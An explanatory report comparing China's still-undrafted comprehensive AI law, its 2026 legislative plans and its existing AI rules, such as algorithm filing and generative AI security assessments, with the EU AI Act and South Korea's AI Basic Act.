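# China's planned AI law compared with the EU AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act

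## What is being compared, and how each system makes law

The European Union and South Korea have each enacted a law that covers artificial intelligence (AI) as a whole, but China has not. In May 2026 the Chinese government announced that it would speed up work on such a law. Officials have repeated the promise since, but they have not published a draft. Any comparison must therefore rely, for China, on official plans, the narrower AI rules that regulators already enforce, and model laws that Chinese scholars have written. These sources differ greatly in weight. Companies risk penalties if they break the rules in force, while the scholars' drafts are not binding and may never have any influence.

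### Two statutes and an announcement

The EU's law is Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, usually called the AI Act. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, proposed it in 2021, and the European Parliament and the Council of the EU (where member states' governments vote) adopted it in June 2024. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026), a law firm's summary. Most of its rules have applied since 2 August 2026, and the last will apply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026. Parliament and Council have amended the Act once, through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) dates to 8 July 2026.

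South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, and it has been in force since 22 January 2026. Its formal name, which translators put into English in different ways, calls it a framework act for developing AI and laying a foundation for trust.

China's cabinet, the State Council, and the Standing Committee of its national legislature, the National People's Congress, each issue a yearly legislative work plan listing the laws and regulations they intend to draft or review. Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026) reports that both bodies released their plans on 11 May 2026. Both plans mention legislation on the "healthy development" of AI. The National Development and Reform Commission, the country's planning agency, went a little further on 31 July, when its spokesperson promised faster progress on an "AI Law", according to IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程*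 (2026). On 3 November another of the agency's officials, Wang Ruomeng, spoke of "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), which also noted that China still had no national statute devoted to AI. These official statements carry more weight than a scholar's hopes, but none of them creates a duty for anyone.

### How China ranks its rules

China already regulates AI, but not at the top level of its legal hierarchy. The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2023), which governs how statutes are made, sets that hierarchy.

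The Constitution stands highest. Below it come laws, which only the National People's Congress (NPC) and its Standing Committee can pass. The full Congress, which normally meets once a year, makes "basic laws" on crime, civil matters and state institutions; the Standing Committee meets far more often and makes the rest. Then come administrative regulations, which the State Council adopts and the premier signs. Departmental rules rank below both. Ministries and other central agencies issue these on their own authority, and most of China's AI rules are of this kind. Provinces and larger cities pass local regulations as well, which must also give way to laws and to State Council regulations. (The word "basic" is a trap here. A Korean "Basic Act" sets out the general framework for a policy field and has the same rank as any other Korean Act. A Chinese "basic law" is one reserved for the full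 Congress. An AI law would more likely come from the Standing Committee, since the project is in that body's plan.)

A departmental rule is binding, but under Article 91 of the Legislation Law, ministries may use such rules only to carry out laws or the State Council's regulations, decisions and orders. Without a basis in one of those, a rule may not reduce the rights of citizens or companies, add to their obligations, or expand the powers of the ministry that wrote it. A regulator that wants to impose a new duty on AI developers must therefore base it on a higher-level measure, such as an existing statute on data or network security. The legislature can create such a duty without an existing basis. Article 11 also reserves some matters for laws alone, including crimes and their punishments, penalties that take away personal freedom, and the "basic civil system", which would arguably include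 a new scheme of liability for harm that AI causes.

Departmental rules all have equal authority, and a law would outrank them. When a subject falls under two or more agencies, they must issue a rule jointly or ask the State Council for a regulation. If their rules conflict, the State Council decides between them. AI touches the work of nearly every ministry, so several agencies often sign a single Chinese AI rule.

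The bodies at the top are largely responsible for enforcing the ranking. Agencies must file each new rule with the State Council within 30 days, and the State Council can change or annul any it finds inappropriate. The Standing Committee can annul a State Council regulation that contravenes a law. This system is usually called "recording and review" in English. NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023), an analysis on a website that follows the Chinese legislature, treats it as the means of enforcing the whole hierarchy.

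Existing rules that contradict a new AI law would need to be changed or annulled, but the others could stay. A conflict with an older law of equal rank would be harder to resolve. New provisions normally prevail over old ones, and special provisions over general ones, so the two principles lead to opposite results when a new general AI law conflicts with an old special clause about, say, personal data. If it is unclear which provision should apply, the Standing Committee decides.

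Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, describes the current arrangement as a deliberate sequence. In an interview for Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026), Zhi said "small, quick and flexible" legislation comes first, then rules for particular problems, then a more systematic body of law. The account is sympathetic and comes from a scholar at a state institute, but it fits the record because departmental rules are quick to make and a ministry can replace one without going through the legislature.

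### From a line in a plan to a law

The NPC Standing Committee draws up five-year and yearly legislative plans, which its leadership group, the Council of Chairpersons, approves. The State Council's own yearly plan must fit with the legislature's. The Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会２０２６年度立法工作计划* (2026) sorts bills into three tiers. The first holds 15 bills already under review, three of which had passed by the time of publication, and the second holds 19 bills due for a first review during the year. The third, which includes AI legislation, holds preparatory projects that the responsible bodies are to research and draft, with no date for a review.

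The next step is drafting the bill, which a ministry often does. For a law of a "comprehensive or fundamental nature", however, Article 57 of the Legislation Law allows the legislature's own committees or staff to organise the drafting. If the subject is technical, they may also invite outside experts or commission a university to help. An AI law seems to meet both conditions, which is one reason to read the scholars' drafts with some care even though they have no legal standing.

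The State Council can then submit the bill to the Standing Committee. So can several other state bodies, or any ten members of the Standing Committee acting together. The Council of Chairpersons controls the agenda and may send a bill back for more work first. Once a bill is on the agenda, the default is three readings at three separate sessions:

1. At the first, the sponsor explains the bill and members discuss it in groups.
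2. At the second, the Constitution and Law Committee, which gathers the comments and revises the text, reports on its changes and on the main points in dispute.
3. At the third, the same committee reports on the results, and members discuss the revised draft before a vote.

After a session, the legislature publishes the draft for at least 30 days of public comment, unless the Council of Chairpersons decides otherwise. Outsiders would therefore normally expect to see an official text of an AI law by the first reading at the latest. Adoption requires a majority of all Standing Committee members, including those absent. The President, who has no veto, then promulgates the law as a formality.

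NPC Observer estimates that three readings typically take six to fourteen months, but actual times vary much more widely. A bill with broad agreement can pass after two readings, and a narrow amendment or emergency measure after one. Some bills need more than three. Wan (2026), in *How do National People's Congress and its Standing Committee work in legislation*, recalls that the Standing Committee reviewed the draft property law seven times before sending it to the full Congress, and the securities law five times before a vote. If disagreement stalls a bill for two years, the Council of Chairpersons may end its review.

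The law against cross-border corruption, which was in the second tier of the 2026 plan, shows how fast the process can go. It had its first reading on 25 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), and lawmakers adopted it at the next session, on 6 November, as People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported. That took a little over ten weeks, not counting the time needed to draft the bill. An AI law would affect far more ministries and companies, so it would be unwise to expect the same pace.

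Much of the debate over a Chinese bill may happen in private before its first reading, and by then the bill has probably passed its most important test. The Legislation Law places legislation under the leadership of the Communist Party, and in its 2026 plan the NPC Standing Committee commits to referring major legislative questions to the Party's Central Committee.

### What an EU regulation and a Korean Act leave to others

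The EU legislates mainly through directives and regulations. A directive sets a result that member states must reach, and each state then writes its own law to reach it. Under Article 288 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (EUR-Lex, 2012), a regulation is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States". The AI Act is a regulation, so a software company in Lisbon and one in Helsinki face the same text, and neither has to wait for a national parliament to enact it.

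The Act applies directly, but national governments must still appoint authorities to supervise it on their territory. Much of the technical detail is left to harmonised standards, which are specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows them is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The standards bodies missed two deadlines, and the European Parliament briefing lists that delay among the reasons lawmakers postponed the rules on high-risk AI.

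A Korean Act depends more openly on a second document, the enforcement decree. Under Article 75 of the Korean Constitution, the President may issue decrees on matters that an Act delegates, within limits that the Act defines, and on whatever is necessary to carry the Act out. A ministry drafts the decree and the cabinet discusses it before the President issues it. The AI Basic Act leaves some of its central terms to its decree. For example, it places safety duties on AI systems whose training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) passes a threshold, but it leaves the threshold to the decree, so readers cannot tell from the Act alone which systems are covered.

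This lets the government change the number without returning to the National Assembly, which is useful because the technology changes so quickly. It also gives the executive considerable control over how strict the law is. The decree may not go beyond what the Act delegates, and the Supreme Court makes the final decision on whether it does when the question arises in a trial.

China would probably end up with something similar. Under the Legislation Law, when a Chinese law calls for a supporting regulation, the responsible body has one year from the original law's effective date to produce it, unless the original law sets a different deadline. Companies might therefore learn little from even a finished Chinese AI law until the ministries had filled in the details.

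### Comprehensive law and risk-based regulation

Two terms come up constantly in this field, and people sometimes use them as if they meant the same thing.

A comprehensive AI law is one statute covering AI across all sectors, rather than separate rules for particular uses. Suppose a bank uses one program to score loan applicants and another to answer questions on its website. A comprehensive law would cover both, though the bank's duties might differ for each. Under separate rules, the bank might find one set for credit scoring, another for chatbots, and perhaps none for other programs it uses. China is taking the second approach in revising its Road Traffic Safety Law. The official draft that lawmakers reviewed in August 2026 contains a chapter on autonomous vehicles, Xinhua reported. The two approaches can coexist, and Chinese officials seem to want both. In the November statement that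 Caixin reported, Wang promised a comprehensive law as well as further legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI.

Risk-based regulation imposes more duties on uses of AI that could do more harm. A spam filter and a program that sorts job applications may rely on much the same technique, but a mistake by the filter makes somebody miss an email, while a mistake by the sorting program makes somebody lose a chance at a job, perhaps without ever finding out why. The European Commission's *AI Act* page accordingly gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use, one level below the practices that the EU bans. A spam filter carries almost no duties.

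A law can be comprehensive without being risk-based if it treats every AI system alike, and a rule for a single industry can grade its duties by risk. The EU Act is both comprehensive and risk-based. Chinese officials have called their planned law "comprehensive" but have not said whether or how its duties would be graded by risk.

### Safety, innovation and the state

We can ask three questions about all of this material, finished or not. One is how each system treats safety, meaning which harms it tries to prevent, who has to prevent them, and whether they must act before a product reaches the public or only after something goes wrong. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and officials use it for accidents, data leaks and threats to political stability, so a Chinese and a European official can agree on the need for "safe AI" and mean quite different things.

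Another is innovation. Governments can help AI companies by giving them money, data or computing power, or by asking less of them through exemptions, delays and trial schemes. People disagree about whether any of these measures belong in the same statute as the safety duties. The headline of the Legal Daily interview is an appeal to give encouraging innovation a prominent place in China's law, and the Korean legislature put "development" ahead of "trust" in the name of its Act.

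State oversight, the last of the three, covers both how governments supervise companies and how the law regulates the state's own use of AI. For companies, it matters which agency supervises them, what it can demand to see and how much it can fine them. Police forces, ministries and armies also use AI, and a law that is strict with start-ups may impose few rules on these state bodies.

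## China's 2026 legislative plans and what they commit to

The two legislative work plans that China published on 11 May 2026 are the firmest official evidence of what it intends, but both mention AI only briefly. The State Council's plan has one sentence on it in the preface, and the NPC Standing Committee's plan has a few words near the end of a long list. Officials choose this wording carefully, and an item's position in a plan usually gives some idea of how close it is to becoming a bill.

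### What the plans contain

In its preface, the State Council undertakes to improve AI governance and to accelerate "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence", in the translation that appears in China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). It also undertakes to improve legislation on the "common elements" of AI, meaning data, computing power, algorithms, property rights, network security and supply-chain security, and on AI's most important uses. ("Property rights" is the literal sense of the Chinese *chanquan*. China IP Law Update has "intellectual property rights" at this point, while MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026), a regulatory news service's summary, has "data property rights". One version suggests copyright and patents, the other the question of who may own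 and sell data. The Chinese word is broad enough for both.)

The "comprehensive" AI legislation mentioned in the preface has no title, drafter or date, and the lists that follow include no AI law. The lists contain 14 bills that ministries are to send to the Standing Committee, each with a named drafter. For example, the Ministry of Education is drafting the amendment to the Teachers Law, and four financial agencies are drafting the Financial Law together. Another 28 bills are in preparation, and the State Council plans to write or revise 24 regulations of its own.

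More of the listed items relate to the promise about common elements. They include regulations on supply-chain security, which were already in force by June according to a review by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, *China's 2026 legislative work plan* (2026). The lists also include the amendment to the Road Traffic Safety Law with its chapter on autonomous vehicles, a revision of the rules on chip layout designs and, among the regulations in preparation, one on graded protection for computer networks. Most of these projects would probably exist without AI. No item has data, computing power or algorithms in its title.

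The Standing Committee's plan is vaguer still. Its preparatory projects begin with 22 named laws, such as a pharmacists law and an amended Railway Law, followed by projects in four subject areas: the fiscal and tax system, support for agriculture, online abuse, and the healthy development of AI. The work on AI could produce a single law, a short decision, or a set of amendments to older laws. Xu Anbiao, a member of the Standing Committee and of the NPC's Constitution and Law Committee, told Global Times (2026) in March that the level and form of AI legislation still needed study.

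### How much a place in a plan is worth

A preparatory project may move quickly or hardly at all. The law on Antarctic activities and a revision of the Water Law were preparatory projects in the Standing Committee's 2025 plan, and lawmakers adopted both on 6 November 2026, Xinhua reported. An amendment to the Lawyers Law moved faster. It is a preparatory project in the 2026 plan, and the Standing Committee already had a draft to consider in August, according to Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The telecommunications law and the consumption tax law were preparatory projects in the 2025 plan and still are in the 2026 plan.

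A higher place in the plan does not guarantee a result either. The annex to the 2025 plan, the State Council's *《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* (2025), lists 16 bills for submission that year, and five of them reappear in the 2026 list. ADVANT Nctm's reviewers found that the projects carried forward tend to involve hard policy questions. One of their examples is the traffic law, which is written for human drivers with licences and penalty points. An AI law would raise similarly hard questions in almost every chapter.

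The Standing Committee can also consider bills that are not in its plan, such as the revision of the National Defense Mobilization Law, which had its second reading in August 2026. Both bodies allow urgent projects outside their plans on such grounds as national security and defence. In 2026 both added another ground, the development of "new quality productive forces", the official term for growth led by advanced technology. An AI bill would easily fit under that heading, so the government could bring one forward without waiting for a new plan.

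So the plans commit the government to research and drafting, and to nothing beyond that.

### How the AI law left the lists

The State Council's 2023 and 2024 legislative plans both listed a draft AI law. The law firm Akin Gump wrote in *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (April 2024) that the government would submit the draft that year, but no such bill reached the Standing Committee.

The next plan came out in May 2025. The consultancy Trivium China reported in *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025) that the law "did not advance on the priority ladder". This looks closer to a demotion, because the annex no longer listed the AI law even among the 25 bills in preparation.

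The legislature's own plans have been steadier and less ambitious. They refer only to legislation on AI's healthy development, never to an "AI Law". This legislation was a research project in the 2023 five-year plan and became a preparatory project in the 2024 plan, according to *February 2025*, an issue of NPC Observer's newsletter (Changhao Wei, 2025). It has remained a preparatory project since then.

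| Year | State Council's plan | Standing Committee's plans |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Draft AI law, by name | Research project in the five-year plan |
| 2024 | Draft AI law, by name | Preparatory project |
| 2025 | No AI law in the itemised lists | Preparatory project |
| 2026 | No AI law in the itemised lists; "comprehensive legislation" in the preface | Preparatory project |

Officials have not explained why the name disappeared. Chambers' *The Evolution and Imperatives of Artificial Intelligence Governance in China*, an overview from a legal directory, describes a shift from a standalone law towards "healthy development" within the existing legal system, but adds that China was still exploring a unified law. The drafters may have been far from ready, though some text existed. Wei found that an NPC committee had disclosed in its report for 2024 that the Ministry of Science and Technology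 was leading the work and had a "framework draft". ADVANT Nctm treats the May 2026 promise of "comprehensive" legislation as new, but it looks like a partial return to the earlier ambition, because the government has revived the idea without restoring the AI law as a named item.

A Digital Economy Promotion Law might cover some of what an AI law would. It ranks above AI in the five-year plan, and another NPC committee has been drafting it with 18 agencies since May 2024. NPC delegates want it to define who owns and may use corporate, personal and public data. If it does, a later AI law would need to settle fewer questions about training data.

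### What officials have said since

Senior officials raised AI legislation well before the plans appeared. In February 2026 Premier Li Qiang called for stronger AI governance through better laws, policies, standards and ethical guidelines, according to gov.cn, the central government's website. The draft five-year economic plan that the NPC received on 5 March emphasised "safe and orderly" AI and made spreading the technology through the economy a top priority, according to The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026). China Daily's *Top legislature supports reform, development through quality legislation* (2026) reported that four days later the Standing Committee promised in its annual work report to strengthen research on AI legislation, which is very cautious wording.

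Justice minister He Rong went slightly further on 12 March and said China would accelerate the research. He Rong linked it to technological innovation but also stressed the need to guard against risks, according to Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). The minister's statement matters somewhat because the Justice Ministry plans the government's legislative work and drafts laws or organises their drafting. On 27 May, after the plans were published, vice justice minister Wu Zeng repeated the promise of comprehensive legislation. According to CCTV News' *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等* (2026), Wu listed it under promoting science and technology, alongside rules for the low-altitude economy (drones, flying taxis and the like).

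The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) then did most of the public talking about the law. At the agency's briefing on 31 July, spokesperson Jiang Yi promised an "AI Law", a name that the formal plans avoid. The promise came at the end of a list of tasks that ran from basic research to new companies, as reported in Securities Times' *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026). Jiang compared AI to a fine horse that ought to run both fast and steadily. Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業* gives a rather different impression of the law because it devotes more space to other parts of the briefing: closer monitoring of risks, human control over AI, and a response to its effects on jobs and incomes.

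Wang Ruomeng said in the agency's 3 November statement that China would first sum up its experience of governing AI, and described the planned legislation as the main structure of a wider body of AI law. Caixin reported that Wang also promised safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life of an AI system. This suggests the law will consolidate existing practice more than it will start afresh, although nobody has said so directly.

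The language grew firmer over the year, from "research" to "accelerate", but the item's formal position did not change. The Standing Committee session that closed on 6 November produced no AI law, though lawmakers ratified an agreement to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. As of 5 December 2026, there was no 2027 plan and no sign of an AI bill on the agenda of a December session. The Standing Committee's leaders approved the 2025 plan in principle on 13 December 2024 and the 2026 plan on 24 December 2025, then amended each the following April. If they follow a similar schedule, they may decide AI's place in the 2027 plan within weeks, and outsiders may not learn of it until spring.

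### What "healthy development" means

In Chinese legal drafting, *jiankang fazhan*, "healthy development", implies both growth and control, though an English reader could easily miss the second meaning. Development is healthy if it is orderly and safe as well as fast, and the state decides what counts as orderly and safe.

A recent amendment to the Cybersecurity Law illustrates this. In October 2025, Wang Xiang, a spokesperson for the legislature, outlined the amendment's new article on AI in CCTV News' *全国人大常委会法工委:网络安全法拟增加促进AI安全与发展内容* (2025). The new article begins with support for basic research, algorithms and infrastructure, then covers ethical norms, risk monitoring and stronger safety supervision. It ends with the healthy development of AI, which seems to summarize the rest. *China plans to revise Cybersecurity Law to address challenges imposed by AI* (Cao, 2025) translates this aim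 as "healthy and orderly development", while Xinhua's *China weighs draft amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025) uses the word "sound" instead.

The balance between promotion and regulation in the phrase "healthy development" varies. In CSET's English translation of a draft law written by scholars, the opening article lists the healthy development of the AI industry and the regulation of AI as separate aims, so "healthy" leans towards promotion there. (CSET is a research centre at Georgetown University.) Xu made a similar distinction when he told Global Times that legislation should regulate and safeguard AI but also help the industry grow in a healthy and stable way. By contrast, China's 2023 rules on generative AI open with "healthy development" and then impose duties on companies.

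The phrase therefore doesn't indicate how strict the law will be. It could describe a law that subsidises developers or one that requires them to apply for licences. Officials have mostly mentioned the law when discussing innovation, which suggests that promoting AI will be a large part of it. But ADVANT Nctm also noted that the State Council's 2026 plan added "high-level security" to the older goal of high-quality development. Chinese AI policy has long paired development with security, so the law will probably cover both.

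### Now or later

Zhi Zhenfeng, the legal scholar who described China's step-by-step approach to Legal Daily, accepts that China should eventually have a general AI law but argues for patience. In Zhi's view, small, targeted rules have dealt with real problems, such as the misuse of facial recognition. Zhi also argues that industries use AI so differently that a law for all of them might contain only empty principles, whereas a rule for one field can be precise. Future legislators will also be able to learn from court cases, local laws and trial schemes.

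In Zhi's view, the right time depends on how well lawmakers understand

- the way AI itself develops,
- its uses and the industry around it, since this determines what to regulate and how heavily, and
- the existing rules and how regulators apply them in practice.

None of these conditions comes with a test, so it is hard to imagine everyone agreeing on when China has met them. Legislators might never satisfy the condition about how AI develops, because the technology may change again before they finish. The condition about existing rules is easier to meet, since regulators have had special rules on algorithms to apply since 2022.

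Zhi's own priorities for the next three to five years also somewhat weaken the case for waiting. They include rules on the lawful use of training data and on data ownership and trade, the area where Zhi thinks the lack of rules holds the industry back most. Zhi also wants to raise algorithm filing and security assessment above the level of departmental rules, and to settle who is liable among developers, providers and users. Ministries lack the power to do all of this alone. The legislature could do it piece by piece, through amendments like the one to the Cybersecurity Law, but at some point a single statute might be less work.

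Dai Xin, deputy dean of Peking University's law school, gave Legal Daily a different picture of what the statute would be for. Dai wants the legislature to concentrate on a framework with two layers. One would identify the social values and rights that everyone in the AI industry must take into account. The other would settle which body decides each kind of question, and by what procedure. (In English the difference between the two scholars is hard to see, because China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) ran their answers together as one text.)

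A framework law addresses part of Zhi's worry, because lawmakers can decide which agency should respond to new developments in AI without predicting what those developments will be. But a list of values that companies must "take into account" could easily become the empty principles that Zhi fears. The provisions on powers and procedures seem more useful than the list of values, but they are probably harder to pass because they would require ministries to cede authority to one another.

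Others want a law sooner. Li Shiliang, an NPC delegate who heads the Sichuan lawyers' association, told Global Times that the present rules were "fragmented". Li argued that they respond to separate problems and that, without a higher-ranking law to set common principles and divide responsibility, China is poorly placed to deal with risks that cross several fields. This is an objection to Zhi's case, because more sector rules would add to the fragmentation. Security is another motive. In 2024 a group of delegates led by Fang Yan proposed an AI law that would protect state secrets and prevent espionage using AI, according to Wei. A later proposal was more concerned with money. Its aims included state funding and favourable financial policies, according to *National People's Congress announced motion for development of Artificial Intelligence Law* (2025), an entry in Digital Policy Alert's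 database of policy changes. Such proposals show what delegates care about, but delegates submitted 298 bills in 2024 alone, and these proposals rarely change the agenda by themselves.

As a middle course, He Jie, a member of China's national political advisory body, suggested to Global Times that places such as Shenzhen, which passed its own AI regulation in 2022, legislate first and that the national law draw on their experience. This would let lawmakers learn what works before applying rules nationwide. But companies would face different rules in different cities for some years, and local legislatures cannot settle matters that the Legislation Law reserves for national statutes.

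### What remains unknown

- **Who is drafting the law.** The science ministry was in charge at the end of 2024, but the Justice Ministry and the NDRC have made the public statements since. When Wei went through the NPC committees' next set of reports for *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*, they contained no meaningful news of the AI law. The choice could matter a good deal, as a planning agency and an internet regulator would probably begin with different problems.
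- **What it will cover.** "Comprehensive" suggests all sectors. It does not settle whether the law would reach research, freely released models, foreign companies with Chinese users, or AI that the police and other state bodies use.
- **Whether it will sort AI by risk.** Officials have spoken of risk monitoring and of important uses, but have not published any categories.
- **What happens to those who break it.** There are no proposed fines or liability rules, and no official has named the agency that would enforce the law.
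- **When it will come.** The current NPC's term ends in 2028. By late May 2026 the Standing Committee had completed 58 of the 79 top-priority projects in its five-year plan, according to GMT8 Press' *The 2026 legislative work plan* (2026), and the remaining 21 presumably have first claim on its time. If the 2027 plan lists an AI bill for a first review, that will be the clearest sign yet that a draft is nearly ready.

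## The AI rules China already enforces

Officials have hinted that the planned AI law will consolidate existing practice. Most of that practice comes from three departmental rules that took effect between March 2022 and August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, leads enforcement. The rules rank below older statutes on network security, data and personal information. Since September 2026, judges have also had guidance from the Supreme People's Court on lawsuits involving AI.

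### Three rules for overlapping techniques

| Rule | In force since | Issuer | Covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisions on algorithmic recommendation | 1 March 2022 | CAC and three other agencies | Online services that use algorithms to generate, personalise, rank or filter content, or to dispatch orders |
| Provisions on deep synthesis | 10 January 2023 | CAC and two ministries | Online services that generate or alter text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes |
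| Interim measures on generative AI | 15 August 2023 | CAC and six other agencies | Services that generate text, images, sound or video for the public in China |

The 2022 provisions respond more to complaints about platforms than to AI as such. A video app that picks the next clip must tell users that an algorithm is choosing and let them turn personalisation off. Shopping sites may not use customers' habits to charge them unreasonably different prices. Delivery platforms must improve the algorithms that set couriers' orders, pay and working hours. The provisions also extend to control of opinion, requiring platforms to promote "mainstream" values in prominent places such as home pages and trending lists.

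"Deep synthesis" is the Chinese regulators' term for deepfakes and other synthetic media. The 2023 provisions on it place duties on the service that offers a tool and on any company supplying the technology behind it. The service must verify users' real identities, screen what they type as well as what the tool produces, and keep logs. If the tool edits faces or voices, the service must prompt the user to inform the person concerned and get that person's separate consent. (Later rules on labelling AI content and on companion chatbots add to these duties.)

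The generative AI measures followed seven months later. They apply only to services for the public in China, so they don't cover a hospital that gives a model only to its own staff, or a laboratory doing research. Providers must use lawful training data, avoid infringing intellectual property, protect users' personal information, and stop and report illegal content. They must also uphold "core socialist values", which under the measures rules out content such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system. The CAC's first draft, from April 2023, would have required all output to be true and accurate, a standard no language model could have met. The final version calls for providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy.

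In all three rules, the heavier procedures, algorithm filing and security assessment, apply only to services with "public opinion attributes" or the capacity for "social mobilisation". Regulators took the phrase from 2018 rules on forums, chat rooms, live streams and other channels where people can express views or organise. The CAC treats chatbots open to the public as covered, although a private conversation with a chatbot doesn't obviously fit that description.

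### One chatbot, from training data to launch

When a company wants to offer a chatbot to the public in China, its security assessment begins with the training data. China's cybersecurity standards committee published technical requirements in February 2024, and a national standard based on them has applied since November 2025. Under the 2024 document, the company checks each source before collecting from it and rejects any in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful. It then samples the collected data, lists at least 10,000 blocked keywords, and writes three banks of test questions.

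| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark in the 2024 requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, scanned by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to general test questions | 1,000 questions, from a bank of 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the chatbot should refuse | 300 questions, from a bank of 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
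| Questions the chatbot should answer | 300 questions, from a bank of 500 | Refuses no more than 5% |

An answer is unacceptable if it falls under any of 31 listed risks. Eight concern core socialist values and include subversion, separatism, damage to the national image, violence and obscenity. Nine concern discrimination. The rest cover violations of other people's rights, commercial misconduct such as stealing trade secrets, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The question bank must contain at least 50 questions on each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 on each of the others.

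The test in the last row of the table is meant to identify chatbots that avoid breaking the rules by refusing every question. Its questions must cover China's political system, history and culture, so a chatbot that refused to discuss politics at all would fail.

The company, or a firm it hires, runs these tests and sends the results to the CAC's provincial office with the keyword list, the test questions, the user agreement and the company's instructions for annotating its data. Officials try out the chatbot themselves. If they are satisfied, they pass the application to the CAC in Beijing, which makes the final decision.

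Algorithm filing is a separate and lighter procedure. The company uses an online system to submit its name, the type of algorithm, the field of use, a self-assessment report and a summary for the public. The CAC has 30 working days to issue a filing number, which the company must display. The company must report significant changes within ten working days.

For public chatbots, the combined process works much more like a licence than a notification. The search company Baidu, for example, opened its Ernie Bot to the general public on 31 August 2023, once regulators had cleared it. This is stricter than the 2022 provisions suggest, because they allow a company to file up to ten working days after it starts a service. The Chinese word for filing, *bei'an*, also suggests a notification, since it means putting something on record.

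The CAC had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024 and more than 700 by the end of 2025. Companies that build an app on somebody else's registered model register with the provincial office through a simpler process, and the CAC counts those apps separately.

These numbers show that firms can pass the process, at least if they can afford the testing. They are weaker evidence of safety as a European regulator might define it, because the tests mostly examine what a chatbot writes. Whether a very capable model could escape its operators' control or help somebody build a weapon is largely a matter for separate safety frameworks.

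### The AI article in the Cybersecurity Law

The Cybersecurity Law behind these rules did not explicitly mention AI until 1 January 2026, when Article 20 of the amended law took effect. The legislature's spokesperson had outlined the article in October 2025. *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law* (Cowhig, 2026) translates its first paragraph, in which the state is the subject of every verb.

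The paragraph gives companies no new duties and does not mention filing, security assessments or penalties. It is probably useful mainly as a legal basis for departmental rules, since a statutory sentence about supervising AI is more convenient for that purpose than general clauses on networks and data.

Zou Xuegeng, a law professor whose newspaper essay Cowhig translated along with the article, goes further and says the amendment puts into statute experience that had been scattered across various regulations. That seems to overstate what a single paragraph does. It confirms the principle that development and security go together, but the detailed requirements companies have to meet still rest on departmental rules.

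### How courts are to decide AI disputes

The Supreme People's Court issued its 24-article opinion on AI disputes on 7 September 2026. In its announcement, *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026), the court says it drew on existing statutes because China has no dedicated AI law. The opinion's serial number marks it as guidance, one step below the formal judicial interpretations that courts can cite as a legal basis for a judgment, but lower courts will still be reluctant to ignore it.

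Under Article 3, a person harmed by AI must show that somebody was at fault, unless a statute imposes stricter liability. In judging fault, courts are to consider how autonomous and transparent the system was, what risks it carried, what precautions were technically possible, and how far the user could foresee and control the damage. According to People's Daily, the rule requires fault because heavy liability at an early stage might discourage innovation. Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University told the state television programme 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026) that the biggest argument during drafting was over whether any such rules would hold the technology back.

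Physical products that contain AI, such as self-driving cars, are exceptions. They come under product liability, where the injured person has to prove a defect but not carelessness. In *规则转译*, Sun Haoliang (2026) attributes the difference to the kind of harm, because a car can injure somebody directly, whereas generative AI mostly produces information. This is a reasonable starting point, but it fits less well when someone follows medical advice from generative AI.

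**Notice and response.** Article 7 covers cases such as a chatbot inventing a criminal record for a real person. The person notifies the provider, giving proof of identity and preliminary evidence. If the provider then fails to take timely measures, such as stopping the chatbot from repeating the claim, it is liable for the damage. A user who deliberately tricks the chatbot into defaming somebody is also liable, and the provider is jointly liable with that user if it ignores a notice.

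Zhou Jiahai, who heads the court's research office, defended this rule on practical grounds. According to Cheng Zijiao (2026), in the Beijing News commentary *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性*, providers cannot know in advance what users will type and there is too much output to check every item, but after a notice they know what to look for.

The rule comes from the Civil Code's treatment of online platforms, and the analogy is open to challenge. Pan Jingui, a law professor in Chongqing, argues in Procuratorial Daily's *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026) that a platform hosts what others write, but an AI developer shapes the output by choosing the training data, designing the model and filtering its answers. If so, it is hard to justify letting the developer wait for a complaint. Relying on complaints is also a problem because people have no easy way to learn what a chatbot tells strangers about them, whereas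 a defamatory post is public and its victim may come across it. Chinese courts had already ruled both ways before the opinion. People's Court Daily's *技术不是“免责牌”* (2026) mentions one judgment that cleared a provider over a false answer and another that held a provider liable for an invented criminal charge.

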